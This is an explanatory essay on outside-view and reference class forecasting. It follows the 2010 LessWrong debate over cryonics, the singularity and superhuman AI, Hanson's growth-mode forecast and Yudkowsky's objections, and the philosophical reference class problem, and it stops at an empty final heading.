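# The Reference Class of the Unclassreferenceable: Outside Views for Unprecedented Events

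## The outside view and the 2010 argument against believing in a singularity

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, ignoring the details of the present one. An inside view is a forecast based on those details, such as the plan, the people and the causes at work. Someone who wants to know when a new kitchen will be ready can take an inside view by going through the builder's schedule week by week, or an outside view by asking how long the neighbours waited for theirs. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The share of them that finished late is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within the class.

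Psychologists developed the distinction by studying everyday projects. In January 2010 a user called taw published "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable" on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and the future of AI. Taw applied the distinction to three ideas that many of the site's readers took seriously: cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them), a technological singularity (an abrupt transformation of the world, usually by machines that improve themselves) and superhuman AI. Taw argued for assigning very low probabilities to all three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder and best-known writer, was the post's most prominent critic.

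### The curriculum team

The usual illustration of the two views is a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. He and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and Yudkowsky reprinted the passage in a blog post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007). After about a year's work, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many more months they needed for a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall how other teams that had started from nothing had fared from the same stage onwards. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He saw nothing that put this team ahead of the others,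 and thought it was, if anything, slightly below average.

The team dropped the subject and carried on, and the work took another eight years. By then, Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody used the textbook. He also notes that the expert's written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast until someone asked him to.

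Kahneman's diagnosis explains why the method should work. The team had extrapolated from the two chapters it had already written, which were easier than the rest and came when the team was most committed. It also hadn't allowed for the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that held it up. Each mishap was too unlikely to plan for, but something was likely to go wrong in a large project. A forecaster who starts from other teams' completion times doesn't have to foresee any of this, because those times already include the other teams' delays.

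He makes two reservations that matter for what came later. First, he says the closeness of the forecast in this case was "surely a fluke" and is not evidence for the method; he argues only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Second, the base rate is a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. Someone guessing the height of a woman from New York City should start from the average for the city's women, then guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

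Reference class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes and places the new case in it. Jason Collins, in *The outside view*, mentions its use on the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail line. In the simplest case, he explains, the forecaster simply uses the average overrun of past projects as the forecast for the new one.

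### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named the team's error the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than similar projects did. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found little earlier research on it and ran five studies, mostly on students and their coursework.

For the first study, the researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing honours theses and asked when each would hand the thesis in. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The researchers had also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those answers averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even their own worst-case date. Students who predicted later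 dates did tend to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions were informative, but overall they were too early.

In another study the team had students think aloud while predicting when they would complete an assignment. On average, 74% of a student's remarks were about how the work would go and 7% were about past experience. The researchers therefore tried to make people use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and asked when they would finish it. A control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described how they had done on similar assignments, which barely helped. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and write a plausible story in which that happened. They predicted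 7.0 days and took 7.0.

The outside view removed the third group's optimism but didn't make its predictions more accurate. The group's errors now fell evenly on both sides of the actual finishing date, but the typical miss was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the control group. The students' own records would also have misled them. They remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline, which for a two-week deadline means day 12 or 13, but those with two weeks finished after 9.1 days on average. Buehler and colleagues say that a forecast copied from the record would have been far too pessimistic. In the last study, observers who predicted when other people would finish also tended to name too late a date.

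Yudkowsky had described several later experiments in *Planning Fallacy* (2007). In one, students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project, and 13%, 19% and 45% of them finished by those dates. In another, Buehler's group asked some people to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made people more optimistic but didn't make them finish earlier. In a further study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, as they said they had with earlier essays. Their past record would have been an exactly correct forecast, unlike that of the students with the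 tutorial.

Yudkowsky advised asking how long similar projects had taken and ignoring whatever seemed special about the present one. The answer would sound hideously long, but he wrote, "This answer is true. Deal with it." He limited this advice to tasks broadly similar to a class of earlier projects, and most of the later dispute is about that condition.

### The argument of January 2010

The post applied this advice to the beliefs of the people who gave it. Its first premise is that the outside view is more reliable than the inside view. Taw conceded that finding the right reference class can be difficult, but argued that using one is still better than guessing without looking at how similar cases went. Even where the data are good enough for an inside view to succeed, taw expected the outside view to be about as accurate.

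The second premise is a set of track records. Promises of eternal or very long life form a huge class with a success rate of 0%. Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and beliefs in almost omnipotent beings have the same rate. For predictions that rest on technology nobody is yet close to having, taw put the rate at perhaps more than zero but "ridiculously tiny". Cryonics promises long life and relies on distant technology, the singularity would be a new world, and a superhuman AI would be an almost omnipotent being. taw therefore concluded that all three deserve very low probabilities, although many LessWrong readers thought them likely or nearly certain.

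The post ended with three ways to resolve the conflict. The first was to accept the low probabilities, as taw did. The second was to find a convincing reference class in which cryonics, the singularity and superhuman AI are highly probable; taw invited people to try but doubted that it would lead anywhere. The third was to show that a kind of situation exists where the outside view is consistently and badly wrong and the data are too poor for precise prediction, yet people can still somehow predict reliably.

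### Objections to the premises

Commenters first objected to the post's claimed success rates of zero. The post contains no list of cases and no count, and one commenter asked for a dataset of big long-range forecasts about science and technology with their outcomes. Someone who gives cryonics a 5% chance has no reason to lower that estimate until the critic can show that well under 5% of comparable forecasts came true. Nobody in the thread had such figures. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can check a promise of eternal life in heaven, so it is odd to count it as a failed prediction.

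A third, more fundamental objection came from a commenter who argued that the outside view is meant to correct people who have reasoned through a plan and overlooked the ways it can fail or run late. The reference class should therefore consist of cases where somebody had a plan. Religious promises and beliefs in gods had no real inside view, so their record is a poor guide to how often worked-out technical proposals fail. The commenter did not object to the class of distant technology. That seems right, and it leaves taw with only the class for which the post did not claim a success rate of zero.

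Several people noticed that the argument would rule out any invention. Before something is first invented, either nobody has tried to make it or every attempt has failed. That was true of heavier-than-air flight in 1902, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Another example, from one commenter, was the mass production of processors with 16-nanometre features, which had never happened in 2010 but was happening within about five years. A usable reference class has to separate feasible attempts from foolish ones, and "has not been done yet" includes both. A commenter sympathetic to taw offered a partial defence, though it doesn't save the post as written. The commenter accepted that aircraft, nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War all came, but said that economic growth stayed near 3% a year and countries' power remained proportional to their size and spending. On this reading, past cases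 are evidence only against unprecedented events changing very much, not against their happening. Others thought it absurd to say that nuclear weapons had not changed international relations. The defender admitted that the industrial revolution was a better counterexample, but called it "hardly one event".

The industrial revolution is the difficult case for the claim about new worlds, because people who lived through it did see one arrive. Critics added agriculture, the internet and the evolution of humans from earlier hominids. According to taw, these were slow, gradual changes. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero as well. This was not quite fair because, as another reader objected, a person can expect great changes and still doubt that they will come quickly.

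But the reply about gradual change weakens the argument more than it seems to. It replaces the premise that new worlds never come with the premise that they never come quickly, which is evidence against a sudden singularity but hardly any against superhuman AI that arrives over several decades. The post also counts beliefs, whereas the critics were counting events. Prophets of a new world may have been wrong every time, even though new worlds arrived that few people had predicted. In that case, the record would be evidence that prophets are unreliable, but it wouldn't measure how often the world changes.

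One critic applied the argument to an absurdly long timescale. For tens of millions of years after the dinosaurs died out, little of note happened until human culture appeared, and a forecaster just before then would have expected more of the same. A commenter on the other side replied that such a forecast gives only probabilities, and that the probability of something more extreme than anything before depends on the number of cases. If the cases were independent draws from one unchanging process, the probability that the next would exceed all *n* before it would be 1/(*n* + 1), which is large for a handful of cases and tiny for thousands. The commenter admitted that real cases are almost never close to independent. The probability also depends on what counts as a case, since fifty thousand years of history can be one case or fifty thousand.

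Many commenters took up the invitation to propose a better class. Cryonics looks hopeless when classed with promises of eternal life, but more plausible when classed with techniques for bringing people back from what doctors would once have called irreversible death, such as heart transplants, cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the defibrillator. The singularity likewise looks unlikely when classed with prophecies, but more plausible when classed with enormous changes in society, many of which have involved new ways of handling information. A small change to the class reverses the conclusion, and Yudkowsky called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis".

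One commenter offered an explanation for this. Sorting cases by their visible features works when it also sorts them by the hidden features that determine their outcomes. Cryonics resembles religion in the hope it offers and surgery in the physical theory behind it, and the track records don't show which resemblance determines whether it will work. This weakens taw's classes but doesn't establish the critics' own. The success of heart transplants, for example, doesn't make it likely that anyone will revive a frozen brain. The critics also chose most of their classes knowing the answer they wanted.

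The evidence for the remaining premise, about reliability, came from theses, essays and shopping, where the forecaster has many similar cases and a known tendency to optimism. A commenter concluded that the method applies to the singularity only if the direct arguments for a singularity are also biased towards optimism, and asked where the flaw in those arguments was. A reply in the thread was that there is no evidence that an inside view is free of bias. It is fair to ask for such evidence, but one can get it by checking how inside views have done on problems of the same kind. For longer horizons, a defender of the method pointed to repeated fears that coal, food or oil would run out and end economic growth. The details looked alarming each time, but anyone who had just looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2 or 3% a year. Yudkowsky answered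 that these were cases where things had turned out the same way as last time.

When pressed on this, taw was less dogmatic than the post's zeros suggest. Taw wrote that the outside view might well be a bad way to analyse some situations, and that the question in the post was what such situations look like and how anyone could tell they were in one.

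## Hanson's growth forecast and Yudkowsky's objection to it

Taw used the outside view to predict that nothing very dramatic would happen. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also began with past cases but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He expected that within about a century the world economy would probably speed up until it doubled in weeks. Their forecasts differed because Taw had classed the singularity with failed prophecies, while Hanson classed it with the few times economic growth had changed pace. Yudkowsky also expected an upheaval, but he disputed that anyone could use the history of farming and factories to predict what it would be like.

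### Four growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson treated history as a series of growth modes, long eras in which the economy, or whatever preceded it, doubles at a roughly steady rate. He used estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) going back two million years. People lived near subsistence for most of that time, so the early figures are really population estimates. For the era before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains, though he noted that this isn't directly comparable with economic output.

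He fitted two models. One adds exponential curves, so the fastest-growing curve eventually dominates. The other blends an older mode *x* with a newer mode *y* by the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to the bigger mode, and an *a* near zero makes the change very gradual. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry, so farming took over sharply and industry slowly. Dividing each doubling time by the next gives the speed-ups in the table.

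| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum model | Speed-up | Doubling time, blended model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 148 times | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farmers | 860 years | 267 times | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 times | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every three weeks if it sped up 267 times, or every three months if it sped up 57 times. Yudkowsky quoted Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks and listed the 15-year figure beside it, but the shorter forecast comes instead from the blended model, in which the industrial revolution is still unfinished and the economy is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. From that figure, Hanson calculated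 a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He preferred this model, and in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* he again put industry's "real" doubling time at about six years.

His article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), has the same mismatch. It applies speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to an economy that doubles in about 15 years and gets a new doubling time of a week to a month. That result requires a starting doubling time of about six years.

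When Hanson first announced the idea on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a much wider range for the next doubling time, from one month to four years. The four-year figure comes from the sum model, which needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming and modern industry. The step from 58 years to 15 is a speed-up of only about four times, and another step of that size would bring the doubling time down to four years. So the forecast depends heavily on whether the industrial revolution was one transition or two.

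Hanson's forecasts of when the change would come were even less precise. In IEEE Spectrum he counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which makes the next transition look overdue. Brains had doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and 16 doublings of industry would put the transition at around 2075. He also tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The sum model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The blended model predicted 22-fold because it placed the full arrival of industry 40 years too late, though its final doubling time was almost the same as when fitted to all the data. Hanson concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so the test doesn't show that the method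 could have foreseen the industrial revolution.

### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky thought that an outside view needs many past cases, and that the new case must differ from them no more than they differ from each other. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he illustrated this with imaginary records of well over a hundred homework assignments, which students planned to finish eight to ten days before the deadline but finished only one or two days before. A new student says she planned to finish her last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, and finished them one, one and two days early. She now plans to finish the next one eight days early. In Yudkowsky's view, a forecaster should predict that she will finish one day early, and offer her a bet when she protests that this time is different.

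Yudkowsky agreed that the forecaster could stop there. Nobody needs to know exactly why students run late, because roughly the same forces must be at work each time. He compared the forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls.

Hanson's growth modes don't meet this condition. Brains, bands of hunters and factories differ greatly from one another, and a self-improving AI would differ from all of them. Yudkowsky called the extrapolation interesting, though he didn't believe it. He objected more to what he took to be the accompanying advice, that reasoning about the inner workings of such an AI would probably make the estimate worse. The experiments on students and shoppers don't show that growth curves predict AI better than causal reasoning does.

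Yudkowsky had first made this case in June 2008, in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue he posted just after Hanson presented the growth forecast on their shared blog. It begins with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* that because waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, life must also come from death, so souls survive in the underworld. Yudkowsky's Plato knows the research on planning, and whenever his opponent, Phaecrinon, points out a difference between death and sleep, Plato compares him to a software manager making excuses for a late project. Phaecrinon answers that a candle burns out and doesn't relight, and that nothing in the method shows whether a life is more like a candle or a night's sleep. He also points out that engineers worked out how to land on the Moon before anyone had done it. Plato replies that people trust engineers because their calculations have succeeded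 before. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the rule against inside views has limits, and says the only question is where they lie.

The dialogue gives Plato serious arguments. He points out that a poor estimate can still be the best one available. For example, someone who has only ever watched humans sleep should use human sleep to guess how long a cat will sleep. The dialogue ends with his point that people who argue about causes may find it easier to settle their differences but may settle on something foolish, and that either of two conflicting outside views could still be more accurate.

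In a comment soon afterwards, Yudkowsky ranked three methods. He put the precise inside view first, as in aerospace engineering, where exact laws govern well-understood parts. He put the outside view second, for cases with plenty of samples, and the imprecise inside view last, calling it weak and confusing. In doing so he conceded a good deal to Hanson, because an imprecise inside view was the only kind anyone had of self-improving AI. Yudkowsky preferred it for AI only because he thought no suitable sample existed.

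### Trends and their causes

That November the two men debated the matter in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The main subject was the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI improving AI. Yudkowsky objected to forecasting it from past growth. He argued that we have reason to expect a trend to continue only while its "causal generator", the underlying process that produces the outcomes in a set of past cases, stays the same.

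Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, often described as a doubling of computing power every 18 months. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended this trend far past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky was willing to extend it from 2008 to 2015. But Moore's law depends on the work of human engineers, who have always thought at the same speed. If minds that think a million times faster took over, they would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and it would be very strange if their next generation of chips still took 18 months.

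In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky showed that an equally simple extrapolation gives a very different result. Suppose the researchers run on the computers they design. The first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months. The researchers are now twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, then four and a half, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point computing speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky didn't believe this forecast, since physical limits would intervene. He used it to argue that progress should at least become faster than the old trend.

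One commenter objected in 2008 that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation needs more of their help just to keep the doubling time the same. The problems get harder as the tools improve, the commenter argued, and this might continue. Yudkowsky later answered that the difficulty would have to jump at exactly the moment AI took over the research, which would be an odd coincidence. His answer is convincing for a millionfold increase in speed, but much less so for a modest one. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments and factories.

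Yudkowsky called this kind of causal reasoning the weak inside view because it yields only loose, qualitative predictions. It can support "things should speed up here" but not a particular doubling time, and he would rely on it only when the arguments heavily favored one side. In the 2013 report he linked it to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but they observed this while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should model the things that stay fixed when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

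The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust a trend whose causes are about to change, but it doesn't show that the replacement model is right, and Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The critique also applies better to Kurzweil, who extended a trend through a change in its causes, than to Hanson, who predicted that the present trend would break. Hanson's past cases are themselves changes in what drove growth, and in the blended model each multiplied the growth rate by a broadly similar amount. Yudkowsky asked why the amounts should have been similar and whether the same reasons still applied. Hanson's paper partly answers this by suggesting that each new mode of growth may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. That could explain why a transition comes after a certain number of doublings, but not why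 growth then becomes about 150 times faster.

### Hanson's defence

Hanson had been pressing Yudkowsky on this for a decade. On a mailing list in September 1998, he asked where Yudkowsky got his conclusions about superintelligence, if not from other processes in which intelligence grew. Yudkowsky (1998) replied, in effect, that he had designed the thing and was explaining how he thought it would work.

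Hanson replied to the 2008 dialogue that he had never claimed outside views always win. He thought they deserved as much attention as inside views and usually got less. He agreed that comparisons become less useful as the things compared become less alike, but he saw no point at which they suddenly become useless. For a comparison to be useful, two things need only share some useful abstraction, a description that keeps certain features and ignores the rest. Many good abstractions in social science include little detail about causes, and Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky undervalued them because he didn't know the field.

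Yudkowsky had listed four developments and thought any one of them would invalidate the comparison with the human economy: AI that could redesign itself completely, thought at the speed of transistors, molecular manufacturing, and minds that build other minds and choose their motives. Hanson replied that the economy has always improved its own means of improvement and that manufacturing has long been getting more precise, so he thought more of either would continue the old system.

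During the November debate, Hanson illustrated the point with a hammer. Someone packing a tool kit cares about a hammer's weight and volume, so comparing it with a mask by colour would be superficial. The same comparison would suit someone decorating a wall, who cares about colour and texture. No feature is deep or shallow in itself, so calling his comparison a "surface analogy" did not settle whether it was sound. He argued that an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky described it, was a sudden speed-up in growth caused by stronger feedback, and that thousands of economists had spent decades testing ideas about that kind of process.

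Yudkowsky asked how anyone knows which abstraction to use. Weight and volume are not enough for the tool kit, because a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but won't fit. People notice the omission by imagining the act of packing, which is causal reasoning. He argued that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI together as "singularities" likewise assumes most of Hanson's conclusion. This seems right, and it means that Hanson's outside view depends on an inside view to choose its cases, but it doesn't show that he chose badly. In 2010 Hanson accepted that the two views lie on a continuum. He cared about how well grounded the abstractions were and how long a chain of inference they had to support.

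By that standard Yudkowsky's case looked weak. He reasoned about "optimization", roughly the power of a process to search for things that meet a goal, and Hanson objected that few other analysts had adopted his concepts or tried them on a range of events. Hanson offered one test, a team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart in the 1960s. The team built tools to help it build better tools, and it introduced the public to the mouse and an early form of hypertext. If self-improving tools could ever carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team was a promising candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Yudkowsky found the comparison with self-improving AI astonishing, since better tools hadn't redesigned the minds of the people using them. That difference is real, but it also leaves his theory without a past case to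 test it on.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century. They differed mainly over whether a single hand-programmed AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability of that at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson instead expected people to copy human brains into software, and cheap copies of skilled workers to speed up the whole economy.

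### The charge of halting the conversation

In his 2010 essay, Yudkowsky also accused Hanson and taw of using "Outside view!" to stop an argument. In a June 2008 post, Hanson had warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next singularity as an exception. He had also suggested that people favour inside views to show off their inside knowledge, so anyone who then offered a causal argument already looked vain.

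Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had continued to do so long after that post. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to stop discussion, but maintained that he had done so in the post and that taw's post was worse. Another reader usefully distinguished ending a conversation from predicting that a certain kind of evidence will turn out to be poor. Hanson had done the latter. His remark about showing off was unfair, but he debated the subject for weeks, so he was hardly refusing to discuss it. The charge of trying to stop discussion is also too strong against taw, whose post ended by inviting counterexamples.

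### Missing dates and scarce cases

Neither man had a forecast that others could easily check. Yudkowsky's firmest prediction was that "Eventually, some AI will go FOOM", meaning that it would improve itself explosively, and a commenter complained that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. When another commenter pressed him in 2010, he said that his probability peaked 20 to 40 years ahead and then tailed off slowly. He didn't get those dates from the weak inside view, which he said couldn't provide them. He also admitted that he could hardly think of a historical case in which the causes had changed and this kind of causal reasoning could be compared with extrapolating the trend, so nobody could say which was usually more accurate. Under the rule of trusting the weak inside view only when the arguments are lopsided, forecasters still have to judge for themselves how lopsided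 the arguments are.

Hanson's forecast rested on three speed-ups. One of them starts from the size of animal brains, and only two population estimates cover everything before 10,000 BC. Even if the speed-ups were independent draws from the same distribution, a fourth would have a 1/4 chance of exceeding all three and a 1/4 chance of falling short of all three. The next doubling time would therefore have an even chance of falling outside the range of three weeks to three months. Hanson was no more confident than that. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of failure at between a quarter and a half. Counting three speed-ups also assumes that history divides into separate modes. The Cold Takes blog's *a note on historical economic growth* points out that the rapid growth of the last two centuries could equally have come from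 continuous acceleration, in which case there were no separate speed-ups to count.

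## Choosing between rival reference classes

Taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI largely because each compared it with something different. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no obvious rule for choosing which class to use. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem of rival reference classes with a rodeo. Of 1,000 spectators, only ten paid to get in. Ten spectators were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. The crowd is easy to discard because the other two classes are narrower,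 but neither of those contains the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable data doesn't help, because Alfred is the only person in the class of Canadian scouts.

The answer can be worked out from the exact counts. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and that must be Alfred. Someone who knew only the three percentages couldn't work this out.

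Philosophers usually treated the problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the rival views have it as well. The classical view gives equal probability to equally possible outcomes, so its probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are. On the logical view, evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, but that degree varies with the language used to describe the evidence. On the propensity view, a probability is a physical tendency of some set-up, and someone has to decide which features belong to the set-up.

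That leaves subjectivism, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. A subjectivist who asks only that beliefs be consistent with one another avoids the reference class problem, but Hájek calls this a "no-theory" theory because it leaves unclear why anyone should be guided by such probabilities. If the subjectivist adds that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies. Hájek himself argues that probabilities are always relative to a condition. Alfred has one probability of having sneaked in given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and the two don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which one to act on. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by replacing base rates with degrees of belief.

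### Climate science and a bear

Reference class tennis is a way of arguing, whereas the reference class problem can arise for someone forecasting alone. Yudkowsky used the phrase "reference class tennis" in November 2009, in a comment on an earlier post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009). In that post, taw began with Hanson's remark that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong, and asked what follows for climate change.

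Taw thought that if climate research belonged with mainstream science, people should believe it and ignore the doubters. If it belonged with highly politicised science, it would be far more likely to be completely wrong, and the doubters' chances of being right would be not much worse than the mainstream's. If it belonged with scientific predictions of doom, such as Paul Ehrlich's warnings about overpopulation, it would almost certainly be wrong. Taw used politicised science to judge the effect on the climate and predictions of doom to judge the effect on human welfare, but saw no clear grounds for preferring any of the three classes. The choice seemed as subjective as a Bayesian prior (the probability someone starts with before seeing the evidence), and, unlike with a prior, no evidence would arrive to bring people's views together.

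The commenters disputed which cases belonged in these classes. Taw's examples of politicised science included nuclear winter and macroeconomics. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, called the list one-sided and named other politicised subjects: genetically modified crops, evolution, and vaccines and autism. Another reader objected that taw had confused mainstream science with mainstream media and asked when scientists had ever agreed that catastrophic overpopulation was certain. These objections are damaging because a base rate is weak evidence if the person using it also chose the cases.

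One commenter mocked the problem using a bear as the example. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are dangerous. Taw replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so that class is even safer, and proposed "animals bigger than me" instead. People who meet a bear don't doubt that it is dangerous, because they know what bears do. Two people could still keep proposing rival reference classes for the bear, but only by ignoring what they know.

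Yudkowsky's advice was therefore to stop comparing and examine the thing itself. A reader answered that this is often too difficult. A schoolchild, for example, can't count the protons in a gold atom and has to judge which authorities to trust. Taw went further and estimated that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone could realistically expect. Taw gave no evidence for this, but reasonably asked whether anyone had shown that Yudkowsky's weak inside view does much better than chance.

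### Three classes for self-improving AI

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky proposed a third reference class for self-improving AI, alongside taw's failed prophecies and Hanson's jumps in growth, such as the start of farming. He said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose huge changes in how optimization works. He counted two of these, the origin of life and the point at which humans began designing things that evolution could not. He concluded from them that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

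He then imagined how people would explain each outcome in hindsight. If a single AI suddenly improves itself far beyond everything else, they will say it resembled the origin of life and not the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will say the whole affair resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Each outcome fits some reference class, so somebody will be able to claim that the outside view was right all along.

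This is a good objection to choosing the class afterwards, but it has less force against someone who commits to a class in advance. The three classes lead to different forecasts, and whoever gave the highest probability to what actually happens will deserve some credit, though not much, since one success can't show that a way of choosing classes is reliable.

Two of the three classes are also defined by their outcomes. Yudkowsky's contains only changes that turned out to be huge, and Hanson's only transitions that sped up growth, so a forecaster can't tell whether AI belongs in either until the outcome is known. Classes like these may help a forecaster estimate how large a change would be if it came, but not how likely it is to come. Taw's class doesn't have this problem, because people can recognise a prophecy before they know whether it will come true.

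Hanson had suggested another class of that kind years earlier. In an October 2005 mailing-list discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson (2005) replied that one could collect all the events that people had predicted and called unprecedented, then count how many happened and how long they took. He thought this would give a useful estimate even with no other information. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster who has to invent a class, because none is obvious from the start, isn't taking an outside view. His test would rule out most of the classes in this dispute, including his own. But it depends on what seems obvious, and taw and Hanson each seem to have found their own class natural enough. Hanson's proposal at least has a definite membership rule, though it lacked the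 data.

### Agreeing on a class or combining several

Taw suggested agreeing on the class in advance, as people can when they forecast the cost of public works. An official who has to compare every new tramline with past tramlines can't switch to a more flattering class when the forecast looks bad. This prevents cherry-picking, but the agreed class may still be wrong. It also works best when the parties don't yet know which class will favour them, and in the dispute over AI, everyone knew what each class implied before proposing it.

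Another suggestion in the thread was to intersect the classes, comparing climate research only with politicised mainstream science that predicts disaster. That gives a more relevant class as long as it still contains enough cases. In Alfred's case the intersection contains one person, and the intersection of failed prophecies, growth transitions and new forms of design may well contain only AI.

Others wanted to use several classes. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's research institute, proposed in 2013 that forecasters combine several models and reference classes, then adjust the result for what they know about the case. David Manheim, a policy researcher, recommended in 2020 using many outside views instead of looking for the single correct one. This makes a forecast less dependent on one arbitrary choice, and it is a useful warning when the classes give very different forecasts.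 But forecasters still have to decide which classes to include and how much weight to give each.

Averaging the figures from rival reference classes can also mislead. Averaging those for scouts and Canadians gives a probability of about 22% that Alfred sneaked in. But nearly everyone at the rodeo sneaked in, and being a scout and being Canadian are each strong evidence of having paid. Together they should count for more than either does alone, whereas an average always falls between the two figures. A commenter on taw's post suggested multiplying the strengths of the evidence instead. Nine of the ten payers were scouts, compared with one of the 990 gatecrashers, so being a scout multiplies the odds that someone paid by 891. Being Canadian multiplies them by 198. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 against Alfred having paid, multiplying by both gives odds of about 1,800 to 1 that he did, which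 is very close to the truth.

The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among payers and among gatecrashers, and the commenter noted that overlapping classes would need a discount. The multiplication also requires counts from a single population. Prophecies and economic transitions don't share one, so nobody can calculate the corresponding numbers for AI.

### Weighted averages for AI catastrophe

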